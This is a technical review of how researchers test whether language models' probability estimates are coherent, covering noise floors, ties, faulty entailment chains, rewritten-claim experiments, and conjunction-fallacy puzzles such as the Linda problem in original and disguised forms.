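A model can give different answers to the same question, so some reversals happen by chance. Suppose a model's answers average 0.45 for a general claim and 0.40 for a specific one, and each answer varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single answers then has a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the specific claim gets the higher estimate in about 24% of such pairs, even though its average is lower.

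Averaging five answers per claim reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.032, and the share of reversed pairs falls to about 6%. Noise can also hide violations. If the average answers were 0.40 for the general claim and 0.45 for the specific one, a single answer to each would show no violation 24% of the time.

When a model rates the two claims exactly alike, the specific claim comes out higher in half of the comparisons that don't tie, however many answers go into each average. Averaging more answers does make the reversals smaller, with the average shortfall falling from 0.028 for single answers to 0.013 for averages of five, which is a good reason to report sizes along with counts.

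The six-point reversal in the hurricane chain may be noise, depending on how much the model's answers vary. If its answers for each Florida claim average 0.43 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a reversal of six points or more happens about 20% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it happens about 2% of the time.

A researcher can use the same reasoning to estimate the noise floor for a whole test, which is the score that a coherent model with equally noisy answers would get. The researcher asks each question several times in separate sessions and measures the spread of the answers. They then replace each chain of average answers with the nearest coherent chain, add random noise of the measured size, and score the result the same way as the real answers. Repeating this replacement, noise and scoring procedure many times gives the estimate. It is cautious because correcting a violated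 pair makes its two probabilities equal, the case where noise causes the most reversals.

Paleka and colleagues build an allowance for noise into a second measure. For a violated pair, it is

(a − b) / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

and the pair fails if this exceeds 0.129. The hurricane pair scores 0.086 and passes again. The threshold assumes a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often the event occurs, which would give a standard deviation of about 0.025 for probabilities near 50%. As Paleka and colleagues point out, this is a chosen setting, not an estimate of any particular model's noise. It is too strict for a model whose answers vary more than that, and too lenient for one that always gives the same number.

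Some models almost always give the same number when a question is repeated. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five runs, so averaging made the forecasts only slightly more coherent. Fluri and colleagues checked for chance effects in a paraphrasing test by asking the same question four times without rewording it. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

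Identical answers to identical prompts do not rule out a strong effect of wording. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, therefore asked some questions in three forms, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". The test compared a model's direct probability for a claim with the one implied by its answers to narrower questions, so the gap should always be zero. Potash measured how much the gap varied between wordings, as a variance σ², and how far its average r̄ over the three wordings was from zero. An average of three noisy numbers is still noisy, so the formula for the persistent part subtracts what remains:

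persistent part² = (mean of r̄² over all items) − σ²/3.

Two models in Potash's study, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average gap, 0.26 on a log-odds scale. The persistent part of that gap was 0.11 for GLM, with a 95% interval that included zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval that did not. GLM's inconsistency may therefore come largely from unstable answers, although the two intervals overlap and the estimates are based on only 83 cases per model.

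The same idea applies to chains, except that only a rise in probability from the general claim to the specific one counts as a violation, since a coherent pair can have a drop of any size. If three wordings of the Florida pair gave rises of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.07, the violation would be persistent. If they gave a rise of 0.06, a fall of 0.02 and a rise of 0.02, wording alone could explain the rises.

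However, variation between wordings is a problem in a way that sampling noise is not, because paraphrases should get the same probability. Subtracting the effect of wording helps isolate errors about entailment between different events, but a large effect is itself evidence that the model assigns probabilities to sentences rather than to the events they describe.

### Ties

Yang et al. and Paleka et al. do not count ties as violations. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, do, on the grounds that the claims in their data always differ by something with a probability above zero. In their example, the broader claim adds the possibility that left-handed and right-handed people have the same IQ. If that means exactly the same average, its probability is tiny, so a model that answers in whole percentages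 could reasonably give both claims the same probability.

Whether ties count as violations can change the result a great deal. If estimates fall as they should in 50 of 100 pairs, tie in 30 and rise in 20, the model scores 80% when ties pass and 50% when they fail. Reporting all three numbers avoids the problem. Freedman and Toni also average five answers per claim, which breaks up some ties caused by round numbers.

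If a model answers only in multiples of 0.05, its smallest possible violation is 0.05, so a test that counts only violations above 0.05 will miss all violations of that size.

### Chains that are not really nested

A claim can look more specific than another without entailing it. "A storm that was a major hurricane over the Gulf strikes Florida" seems to entail "A hurricane makes landfall in Florida", but the storm could weaken to a tropical storm before it arrives. A model that accounts for this could correctly give the first claim the higher probability, and the test would wrongly count this as a violation.

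A forecasting question's rules can differ from its title. Paleka and colleagues give an example titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its rules count any landing up to December 31, 2030. Someone who read only the title would think that a yes to this question entails a landing before July 2030. However, a landing in October 2030 would satisfy the rules and still miss the July date.

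Researchers often use language models to find or check logical relations, because there are too many questions to read by hand. Yang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find their chains, and Paleka and colleagues used a model to reject question sets with the wrong structure. These models can make mistakes. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to list the possible combinations of outcomes in political prediction markets whose logic was already known. The model returned readable output for 124 markets, and 101 of these (81%) passed every check. Newer models probably do better, but mistakes in the chains matter more as the tested models improve, because the mistakes then cause a larger share of the apparent violations. Freedman and Toni checked their generated claims by hand, as did Fluri and colleagues, who still warned that they might have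 missed some faulty ones.

### Passing without any knowledge

A model that answers 0.50 to every question never violates the monotonicity rule, so it gets a perfect result on all four measures if ties pass. Paleka and colleagues note that such a model also passes their tests for paraphrases and negations.

Other questions easily show that this model's probabilities are inconsistent. In 2027, Florida will have no hurricane, only hurricanes below major strength, or at least one major hurricane, so the three probabilities must sum to 1. A model that answers 0.50 each time gives a total of 1.5, and a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.17 per unit staked. Conditional probabilities also reveal the problem, because the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and the model answers 0.50.

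A model could also pass by giving longer claims lower probabilities. To detect this, a test needs some claims that extra words make more general. For example, "A hurricane or a tropical storm makes landfall in Florida in 2027" should get a probability at least as high as "A hurricane makes landfall in Florida in 2027".

Coherence tests cannot detect every uninformed forecaster. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain of one exact outcome is coherent on any set of events, however absurd the outcome. A model that assigned probability 0 to a hurricane striking anywhere would answer 0 to all four claims in the chain and pass every test in this section.

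### A checklist for a sound test

- Have a person check every entailment against the full wording of both claims, including dates and resolution rules.
- Ask about each claim in a separate session, with the same instructions and the same access to information.
- Ask each question at least five times, and put some of the questions in several wordings.
- Report how many pairs fall, tie and reverse, and how large the reversals are.
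- Compare the score with a noise floor estimated from the same model's answers.
- Include longer claims that are more general, and sets of outcomes whose probabilities must sum to 1.
- Report accuracy as well, using the Brier score or a similar measure, once the outcomes are known.

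## Experiments with claims rewritten to be more specific or more general

Freedman and Toni tested the monotonicity rule directly by rewriting several hundred ordinary claims to be slightly more specific or more general, then asking models how likely each version was. Their models date from 2024 or just before, so the failure rates below don't describe current models. The design is still worth studying because anyone repeating the test would face the same choices.

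### How they made the claims

Freedman and Toni asked GPT-4o for claims with a given probability of being true, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. Four versions of the prompt, including one for historical claims and one for scientific claims, produced 200 claims each. After removing near-duplicates and claims that could not sensibly have a probability, they had 517. GPT-4o then wrote a more specific, a more general and a negated version of each claim, guided by hand-written examples. This brought the total to 2,068 claims.

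The rewrites had to stay close to the original. For example, one claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Adding that left-handed people are also more than twice as tall makes the claim more specific, but any reasonable model would give it a probability near zero, so the pair would be useless as a test. Freedman and Toni checked every rewrite by hand and adjusted those that were not properly nested or were too far from the original.

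The researchers used 117 of the base claims to choose a prompt and kept 400 for the test. To save money, they ran GPT-4o on only 100 of these. They ran GPT-4o mini and five open models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on all 400. The open models were compressed to 4-bit weights, which may have made them slightly worse.

### What the models answered

Freedman and Toni obtained probabilities from each model in three ways. With direct prompting, the model wrote a percentage for each claim five times, and they took the average. Chain-of-thought prompting added "Let's think step by step" to the same prompt. In the third method, the model wrote one argument for the claim and one against it, then an argument for and against each of those. A formula then combined the strengths the model assigned to all seven statements. For the two OpenAI models only, they also averaged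 the five most likely number tokens, weighted by probability.

The table shows how often the two probabilities were in the correct order. A "specific pair" is a base claim and its more specific version, and a "general pair" is a base claim and its more general version.

| Readout | Seven models, specific pairs | Seven models, general pairs | GPT-4o, specific pairs | GPT-4o, general pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
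| Direct prompting | 58% | 72% | 66% | 74% |
| Chain-of-thought | 58% | 73% | 66% | 79% |
| Arguments for and against | 58% | 73% | 62% | 82% |
| Weighted number tokens | – | – | 76% | 83% |

On the specific pairs, 58% is not much better than guessing. The original Gemma did worst with direct prompting, at 45% and 52%. However, when the larger models got a pair wrong, their errors tended to be larger than Gemma's.

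Negated claims were even more of a problem. With direct prompting, GPT-4o's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to more than 115% or less than 85% in 46 of 100 cases. Errors that large could easily reverse whether a claim or a close rewrite of it gets the higher probability.

### Ties, noise and the prompt

Freedman and Toni count ties as failures. The weighted-token method takes a weighted average, which almost never produces an exact tie, so its results give a rough idea of how much ties matter. Switching to it raised GPT-4o's score on specific pairs by ten points. If breaking a tie puts the pair in the right order half the time, ties in about 20% of the pairs would explain the whole increase. Freedman and Toni write that the method did not help GPT-4o mini, but their figures show a similar rise for that model, from 63% to 71%.

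Ties probably account for many of the failures, but not all. Even with weighted tokens, GPT-4o got 24% of the specific pairs wrong, and nearly all of those must be real reversals. Freedman and Toni did not estimate a noise floor, so some of these reversals could still be tiny or due to chance.

The prompt may have worsened the results. It included an instruction to "err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities" when unsure. Freedman and Toni had chosen claims with uncertain truth values, so this instruction applied to most of them and would push the estimates in each pair closer together. The models were also instructed to reply with the score and "no other text". If that line stayed in the prompt for the chain-of-thought test, as their description suggests, the models were instructed both to think step by step and to write only a number. That would explain why the averages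 hardly changed, and it would make the experiment weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

With 100 claims, GPT-4o's 66% has a margin of error of about nine points, so its lead over GPT-4o mini's 63% could be due to chance. GPT-4o also wrote the claims it was tested on, which might have helped or hurt its result.

### Why the specific versions did worse

Every model did better on the general pairs than on the specific ones with every readout, usually by more than ten points. The monotonicity rule applies equally to both kinds of pair, so it doesn't explain the gap.

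The difference between the general and specific pairs may come from the rewriting. If GPT-4o's general versions were further in probability from the base claims than its specific versions were, the general pairs were easier. The hand checks would have caught extreme cases but not a moderate difference, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

The gap could also arise if rewriting alone raises a claim's rating, for example because the rewritten sentences are more carefully worded. Suppose a model gives a base claim 40%, and would give the specific version 37% and the general version 43% if all three were equally well written. If rewriting adds five points to both versions, they get 42% and 48%. The general version is still rated above the base claim, as it should be, but the specific version is now wrongly rated above it too. Comparing the specific version directly with the general one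 would remove this effect, since both are rewrites. Rewording the base claim without changing its meaning would also show whether rewriting alone raises its rating. Freedman and Toni report neither check.

The most relevant explanation comes from the Linda problem, where an added detail makes a claim sound more plausible. A scientific claim that names a mechanism or a date can read more like an established finding than a vague one does. A model that rated sentences by plausibility would then often rate the specific version too high, but not always, because detail can also make a claim less plausible. As *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* notes, it is plausible that a person gives birth but not that a man does. A mixture of both kinds of detail could produce a score not far above half, like the one Freedman and Toni found.

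Some independent evidence suggests that models rely on typicality. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones. They could when the possible event was highly typical, but not when it was unusual and word associations gave no clue. The test covered only sentences that are impossible because they confuse living and non-living things, so it supports the plausibility explanation only indirectly. A better test would sort Freedman and Toni's specific claims by whether the added detail makes the claim more or less typical. If models are rating plausibility, the violations should be concentrated among the claims that became more typical.

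### Chains of categories

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, ran a related test on newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used versions trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. They took facts from a database of word meanings and gave the models the start of a sentence, such as "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of". They then compared the probabilities of "flea" and "insect" as the next word. Ctenocephalides felis is the cat flea, and every flea is an insect, so "insect" should be at least as acceptable as "flea".

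A next-word probability is small when many words would fit, so Richardson and colleagues rescaled it:

log-odds of the score = log-odds of the word + C.

C is the entropy of the likely next words, which measures how widely the probability is spread among them, and e^C is roughly the number of plausible alternatives. For example, a word with probability 0.05 and about 20 plausible alternatives gets a score of 0.51.

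The table shows how often the broader word got the higher score in the smallest and largest model of each family.

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270M and 12B) | 65% | 30% |
| Llama 3 (1B and 8B) | 45% | 33% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B and 14B) | 67% | 47% |

The larger models did worse in all three families. In the flea example, the score for "flea" rose from 0.07 with the smallest Gemma to 0.83 with the largest, while the score for "insect" fell from 0.78 to 0.03.

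This probably isn't a violation, although it looks like a severe one that grows with model size. Both words follow the same text, so C is the same for both, and adding it cannot change which word scores higher. The comparison therefore only shows which word the model rates as more likely to come next. Someone who knows that the animal is a flea will normally write "flea", because it tells the reader more, and any probability given to "flea" can't also go to "insect". A larger model that has learned what *Ctenocephalides felis* is should therefore rate "flea" as more likely. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

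Their main score is also different from a check of the order. It calculates the probability that the implication holds, treating the two scores as independent:

1 − P(specific) × (1 − P(general)).

An item passes if this value exceeds 0.75, the result when both scores are 0.5. Scores of 0.20 for "flea" and 0.10 for "insect" are in the wrong order, but they give 0.82, so the item passes.

To find out what the models believe about fleas, a researcher would have to ask "Is *Ctenocephalides felis* a flea?" and "Is *Ctenocephalides felis* an insect?" as separate questions, so that a confident yes to one would not lower the probability of a yes to the other.

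### Questions with an easier question inside

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* avoids the competition between words by measuring confidence in whole answers. Its main tests used a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen that reasons before answering. The model answered each two-step question 16 times, and its confidence was the size of the largest group of matching answers. It then did the same for an easier version of the question that supplies the correct result of the first step. Confidence was higher on the harder question in 31% of cases.

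The model's stated confidence and its probability of judging its own answer "true" gave a violation rate of only 4.9%. The paper attributes this to a ceiling effect. Both measures were nearly always close to 100%, which left little room for any difference.

The 31% is hard to interpret because the easier question gives the model new information. Suppose the full question is where the director of a certain film was born, and the model misidentifies the director as Steven Spielberg. It will confidently answer "Cincinnati" every time. The easier question then names the real director, about whom the model has little information, so its answers vary. Its confidence has fallen, but a coherent person with the same mistaken belief would react the same way. Comparing the two confidences is fair only when the model got the first step (here, identifying the director) right, or at least had no confident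 answer to it. Splitting the 31% by whether the model got the first step right would show how much of it is incoherence.

### Longer chains of dates and places

A model could get a chain of only three levels right by luck. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a way to make longer chains, although its purpose was to make answers more reliable and it did not test stated probabilities.

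Their method first asks Llama 3 8B the same question 100 times. GPT-4o groups the answers by meaning, then builds a set by starting with the most common answer and gradually adding the ones closest to it. If the question is when Brexit happened and the most common answer is 2020, then 2019 joins the set before 2016, even if 2016 was more common than 2019. At each stage, GPT-4o writes a vaguer claim that covers all the answers in the set, so a claim about a city might widen to a region and then to a country. Each question has up to nine target set sizes.

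The vaguer claims were true more often, both on hard factual questions and on ordinary search queries, as they should be if they really are more general. But the method does not guarantee that each claim entails the next, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Given the claim that a man called Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, a model they trained on this data correctly loosened the date to "in the year 1994" at one level of caution. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a common birthdate, which doesn't follow from either version. Anyone using these sequences of claims to test monotonicity would have to check by hand that each claim entails the next.

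The chains would be valuable for that test because they provide probabilities that must follow the rule. The share of the 100 answers that fall within each set cannot shrink as the set grows. A researcher could ask the same model to state a probability for each claim and compare it with the corresponding share. If the stated probabilities went up and down while the shares rose steadily, the problem would lie in how the model rates sentences, not in the spread of its answers.

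### Do models recognize the entailments?

A model that fails to recognize that A entails B may assign A a higher probability than B. In 2023, many models missed even simple entailments. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave models two sentences and asked whether the second was true, false or undetermined given the first. For example, "She planted blue and purple pansies in the flower bed" entails "She planted pansies in the flower bed". On 100 pairs of this kind, humans were right 89% of the time, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 70%, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT 43%.

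Other pairs tested the reverse direction, where the more specific sentence doesn't follow from the more general one. For example, "Susan made a dress for Jill" doesn't imply that she made a long dress. GPT-4 answered correctly in 56% of these pairs and wrongly accepted the more specific sentence in 33%. It made the same kind of mistake in 61% of cases with "allegedly", "probably" and similar words, such as treating "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" as proof that they lived there. So part of its 70% on the valid pairs may have come from a general tendency to say that one sentence follows from another. An earlier version of GPT-4 had the opposite tendency.

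These models are long out of date, and 100 pairs is a small sample. But a test of whether a model recognizes entailment still needs pairs where the entailment fails, because otherwise a model can pass by always answering yes.

### "Probably" and "might"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) includes both kinds of pairs and also covers degrees of belief. The researchers tested 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini, on yes/no questions about what follows from "probably", "might" and "must". They turned reasoning off where they could and set it as low as possible where they couldn't.

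One of their questions expresses the monotonicity rule in words. If Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at the party, will Savir probably be there? The answer must be yes. In a matching question, Savir will probably be there and Ashwin will probably be there, but the answer is no because it doesn't follow that both probably will. If each independently has a 60% chance of being there, the chance that both will be is only 36%.

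| Model | Accepts the valid step (first name / second name) | Rejects the invalid step (one activity / two activities) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% / 95% | 99% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 100% | 96% / 56% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23% / 66% | 95% / 94% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% / 99% | 0% / 0% |
| Average of all 29 | 85% / 89% | 52% / 39% |

The first two columns vary details that don't affect the logic. In the first, the question is about either the first or the second person named. In the second, the premises describe either two people doing one activity or one person doing two things.

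Qwen3 0.6B gets the valid step right only because it nearly always answers yes. GPT-5.4-mini tends to answer no, and it rejects the valid step most of the time when the question is about the first person. Gemma 4 31B makes no mistakes on either, so a model can make this inference without writing out its reasoning.

Models did worse on other inferences. Across all models and both positive and negated questions, accuracy was 74% on whether "probably" implies "might" but 45% on whether "might" implies "probably". Accuracy was also lower on inferring "probably A or B" from "probably A" (57%) than on inferring "probably A" from "probably A and B" (70%). If difficulty with "or" had caused Freedman and Toni's results, general claims that add an alternative should have done worse than specific ones. They did better, so this difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

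Hasan and colleagues report that only nine of the 29 models beat chance both on questions whose answer is yes and on those whose answer is no. Awkward wording explains some of the failures. Opus 4.7 got 78% of questions right when they asked whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", and 21% when they asked "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Many people would take the second wording as an invitation to agree. But when Hasan and colleagues left out all the negated questions, only ten models beat chance on both kinds, so most of the weaker models do tend to favour one answer regardless of the question.

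### Seeing an entailment and using it

A violation in a rewriting experiment can arise in at least two ways. The model may fail to identify that one claim entails the other, or it may identify the entailment and still produce probabilities that are inconsistent with it. Freedman and Toni never asked the models whether the entailments held, so their results can't distinguish between these causes.

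The second kind of failure is plausible when each claim has its own session. In the party question, the prompt contains the specific claim, says how likely it is, and asks about the general one, so the model only has to apply that probability to the general claim. *From Prompts to Posteriors* likewise found far fewer inconsistencies when a model answered related questions in a single chat. Both results suggest that newer models can often recognize the entailment but fail to use it when nothing in the prompt points to it. This conclusion is tentative because the recognition tests and the number tests used different models and sentences.

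After collecting the probabilities, a researcher could show the model both claims from each pair in a new session and ask whether the first guarantees the second, mixing in pairs where it doesn't. Suppose the model gave a 46% probability to a major hurricane in Florida and 40% to any hurricane there. If it answers that the first claim doesn't guarantee the second, it has misinterpreted the claims. If it answers that the first does guarantee the second, but gives the same two probabilities when asked for them separately again, it can identify the relation but isn't using it to set its probabilities.

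## Conjunction puzzles, familiar and disguised

In a conjunction puzzle such as the Linda problem, both claims appear in one prompt, and the longer claim repeats the shorter one and adds to it, so the entailment is easy to see. A model that picks the longer claim has probably made a mistake, but picking the shorter one doesn't show that the model used the conjunction rule, because the puzzle and its answer may have been in its training data.

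### Why the published puzzle is a weak test

The Linda problem has been famous since 1983, and people who write about it usually explain the answer. A model trained on that text can learn that "bank teller" is the right reply to a story about Linda without learning why.

This makes progress on published puzzles hard to interpret. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 older models a set of published psychology questions, including a conjunction problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten questions about beliefs right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Larger models may reason better, but they also memorize more of their training text, and either could produce this trend. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) found that models often chose the conjunction, and that ChatGPT-4 frequently changed its answer when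 asked the same question again. Models from 2026 rarely make the usual errors on the classic tests.

Language models can still fail the original puzzle when asked to imitate people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), six models simulated human participants and rated how probable each statement about Linda was. All six gave "feminist bank teller" a higher average rating than "bank teller", as the human participants did. The gap was 0.95 points for people, and four of the six models had a larger one, including Gemma 4 31B at 2.26 points. A good imitation of people should include their mistakes, so these ratings are little evidence of the models' own probabilities. They show that a model's answer to this puzzle depends on the role the prompt gives it.

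### Changing the words but not the logic

Disguising a puzzle, for example with a new name, occupation or story, makes a model's memory of it less useful. The method goes back to *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024), by Bowen Jiang, Xie and colleagues, who used "token bias" to mean that a model's answers change with words that don't affect the logic. Malek, Ge and colleagues write in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) that the 2024 study changed names, mentioned celebrities, added irrelevant material and replaced words such as "all" with synonyms. According to *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), changing "Linda" to "Bob" was enough to make a model fail.

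The 2024 study compared matched pairs of puzzles with McNemar's test, Hasan and colleagues report. This test ignores the pairs in which the model gets both versions right or both wrong. If the disguise makes no difference, the remaining pairs should split about evenly between those where only the original is right (b) and those where only the disguised version is right (c). The test statistic is

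(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose a model gets only the original right in 30 pairs and only the disguised version right in 10. The statistic is (30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large less than once in 500 tests.

A significant result shows that the wording affects the model's answers, but not why. Changing the name or occupation can also change how well the added detail fits the person, and so how tempting the wrong answer is. Changing Linda to Bob should, if anything, have made the wrong answer less tempting, since most people would find feminism less typical of a man. The model's failure therefore looks more like the result of losing a memorized cue than of the added detail fitting the person better.

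### Jev on two versions of the puzzle

Jev, the typed-decision model that did fairly well on the negation tests described earlier, shows the most extreme difference between a familiar puzzle and a disguised one. Between September 30 and October 5, 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026, *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*) asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original and an edited version 500 times each, with each option listed first in half of the runs.

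| Version | Correct choices | Probability of the correct option when listed first | When listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 of 500 | 93.6% | 86.5% |
| Edited | 0 of 500 | 2.9% | 2.2% |

The paper does not include the edited puzzle, so readers cannot tell whether the important change was to the name, the occupation, the group or the description of the person. It does say that the second option in both versions repeats the occupation and adds membership of a group. By the conjunction rule, the second option therefore cannot be more probable than the first in either version.

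The 500 responses to each version all came from one prompt, and the two prompts were nearly identical, so they test only one original puzzle and one edited puzzle. Imperatrice and colleagues so wrote 30 more scenarios, which varied in topic, language, wording, grammatical quality and the plausibility of the added event. Jev wrongly chose the conjunction in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven scenarios, always wrong on nine, and right about 28% of the time on the other ten, as calculated from the totals.

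Jev was right in 52% of responses when the shorter claim came first and in 40% when the conjunction came first. In two scenarios, reversing the options changed its accuracy from 0% to 100%. The rule does not depend on the order of the options, so Jev cannot have been applying it in those two scenarios.

Imperatrice and colleagues say that their result does not establish that Jev had memorized the original. The edited story might have made the conjunction more tempting. Jev also got eleven new scenarios entirely right, presumably without having seen them before. It was right in all 1,500 responses to three adapted trick questions of another kind, such as one about places in a cycling race, so rewording a puzzle does not always make it fail. Results sorted by the plausibility of the added event would help to separate memory from the effect of a more tempting story, but they do not report these.

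Jev also answers without writing any reasoning, so its failures may not carry over to models that reason before answering.

### Twenty counterintuitive problems, one of them a conjunction

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, each with and without written reasoning. The models averaged 0.96 on 50 textbook probability exercises but only 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 0.84. In a separate comparison, the models did almost perfectly on most of the classic paradoxes, but their performance fell by over 20% on average when the same paradoxes were disguised.

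*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) contains the full set of 20 problems, only one of which is a conjunction puzzle. In that puzzle, a woman named Alice loves looking after her four well-behaved dogs, and the solver has to decide whether one of them, Hercules, is more likely to be "a bad dog" or "a bad but well-groomed dog". As in the Linda problem, the story makes the shared property (bad) unlikely and the added one (well-groomed) likely. The answer is "a bad dog", because every bad but well-groomed dog is a bad dog.

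Avena and colleagues do not discuss the models' score on this puzzle separately. Even if every model had failed it every time, the average for the 20 problems would have fallen by only 0.05. Many of the other problems require a long calculation as well as resistance to a tempting answer. One, for example, involves calculating the expected wait for a bus that may be on strike. So the difference between 0.96 and 0.59 partly reflects harder mathematics, and neither figure estimates how often models commit the conjunction fallacy.

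Some of the stronger models recognized the original puzzle behind the disguise and said so, and in those cases the disguised version did not cleanly test reasoning without memory. Recognition could also lead a model to the wrong answer, as it did with a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant hoping to win a car picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that he knows has no car behind it, and the contestant should then switch. In the variant, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden sheep", which the contestant wants. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one.

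If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, he had a one-half chance of doing so, and if it hides the ordinary sheep, he could not have done so at all. The probability that the contestant already has the golden sheep is therefore

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3,

and the contestant should not switch. Several models still gave the famous answer, which is to switch.

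### The familiar solution to a different question

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, made the same kind of mistake on an altered Linda problem. Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and edited each slightly to make the answer obvious. In their Linda problem, the description of Linda ends with the statement that she is active in the feminist movement. The model must then choose which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. The second option must be right because it is given in the description.

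The o1 model answered "bank teller". It identified the question as a version of the Linda problem, explained the conjunction fallacy, and correctly stated that "A and B" can never be more probable than A. But neither option in the altered puzzle is a conjunction, and neither entails the other, so the rule doesn't apply and the mistake doesn't violate it. The mistake shows that a model can state the rule accurately without checking whether it applies, which is a reason for caution about correct answers to the original puzzle.

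Over the whole set, o1's accuracy fell from 87% on the famous puzzles to 60% on the trivial versions. The newer o3 fell less, from 88% to 74%. These drops probably overstate the problem, because the set favors edits that models get wrong. The people who wrote the trivial versions had instructions to check that large models still gave the old solution or answer, and to try another edit if the models didn't.

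Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with a new story. Every model did better on these than on the versions that resembled the famous puzzles, and o1's score rose from 50% to 59%. They conclude that the resemblance was causing errors. However, o1 and a Gemini model wrote the new stories, and the procedure rejected a story if the model that wrote it then got the answer wrong. This selection alone could have raised the scores.

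### From choices to numbers

Most of these puzzles are forced choices, so they don't test whether a model's separate estimates are consistent. A model could choose "bank teller" every time and still, in separate sessions, give a major hurricane in Florida a higher probability than a hurricane of any strength there. The probabilities that Jev returned don't test this either, because they are split between the two options in a choice and aren't credences in the two claims.

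In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reused an experiment in which Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Biden or Trump was to win various states and combinations of states. Each person answered 78 questions on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 answered the same questions in 553 sessions, each time playing a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the original participants. Its instructions were to give first impressions and to respond as if the result were still unknown.

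| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those errors in which it was rated above both | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 1 of the two candidates' chances in a state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from 1 of the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

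GPT-5 was far more coherent than people on every measure. Some people made very large errors, since an average distance of 1.25 is possible only if some of them gave the four results probabilities that added up to more than 2.

GPT-5's probabilities for the two candidates summed to 1 almost perfectly, yet nearly a fifth of its conjunctions were too high. One possible reason is that the prompt contained only the seven most recent questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so GPT-5's probability for Trump in Ohio was still in the prompt when it gave one for Biden in Ohio. Those answers had dropped out before nearly all the questions about pairs of states, so the conjunction test mostly compared probabilities that had, in effect, been elicited almost separately.

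Many of these conjunctions also left almost no room for error. GPT-5's answers imply that it gave Trump about a 92% chance in Montana and 34% in Nevada. If Trump won Nevada, he would almost certainly win Montana too, so his chance of winning both should be only slightly below 34%. A slip of one or two points can therefore break the rule, and the 18.8% includes errors of any size. Imannezhad and colleagues found that GPT-5's errors were generally small, but they did not estimate a noise floor, so it is unclear how many were random variation.

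GPT-5's errors on "and" and "or" questions were also closely linked. Sessions with larger errors of one kind had larger errors of the other, with a correlation of 0.97, while the correlation for people was only 0.03. Imannezhad and colleagues compare this pattern with an early "quantum" model of human judgment, in which the order in which someone considers two events affects the result. There may be a simpler explanation. In any coherent set of probabilities,

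P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose GPT-5's answers satisfy this equation, but it gives Trump a 36% chance of winning both Montana and Nevada, two points above his chance in Nevada alone. His chance of winning at least one of them is then 92 + 34 − 36 = 90%, two points below his chance in Montana alone. A single two-point error therefore counts as both an "and" error and an "or" error. That would explain why the two error rates are almost equal and why the errors are correlated.

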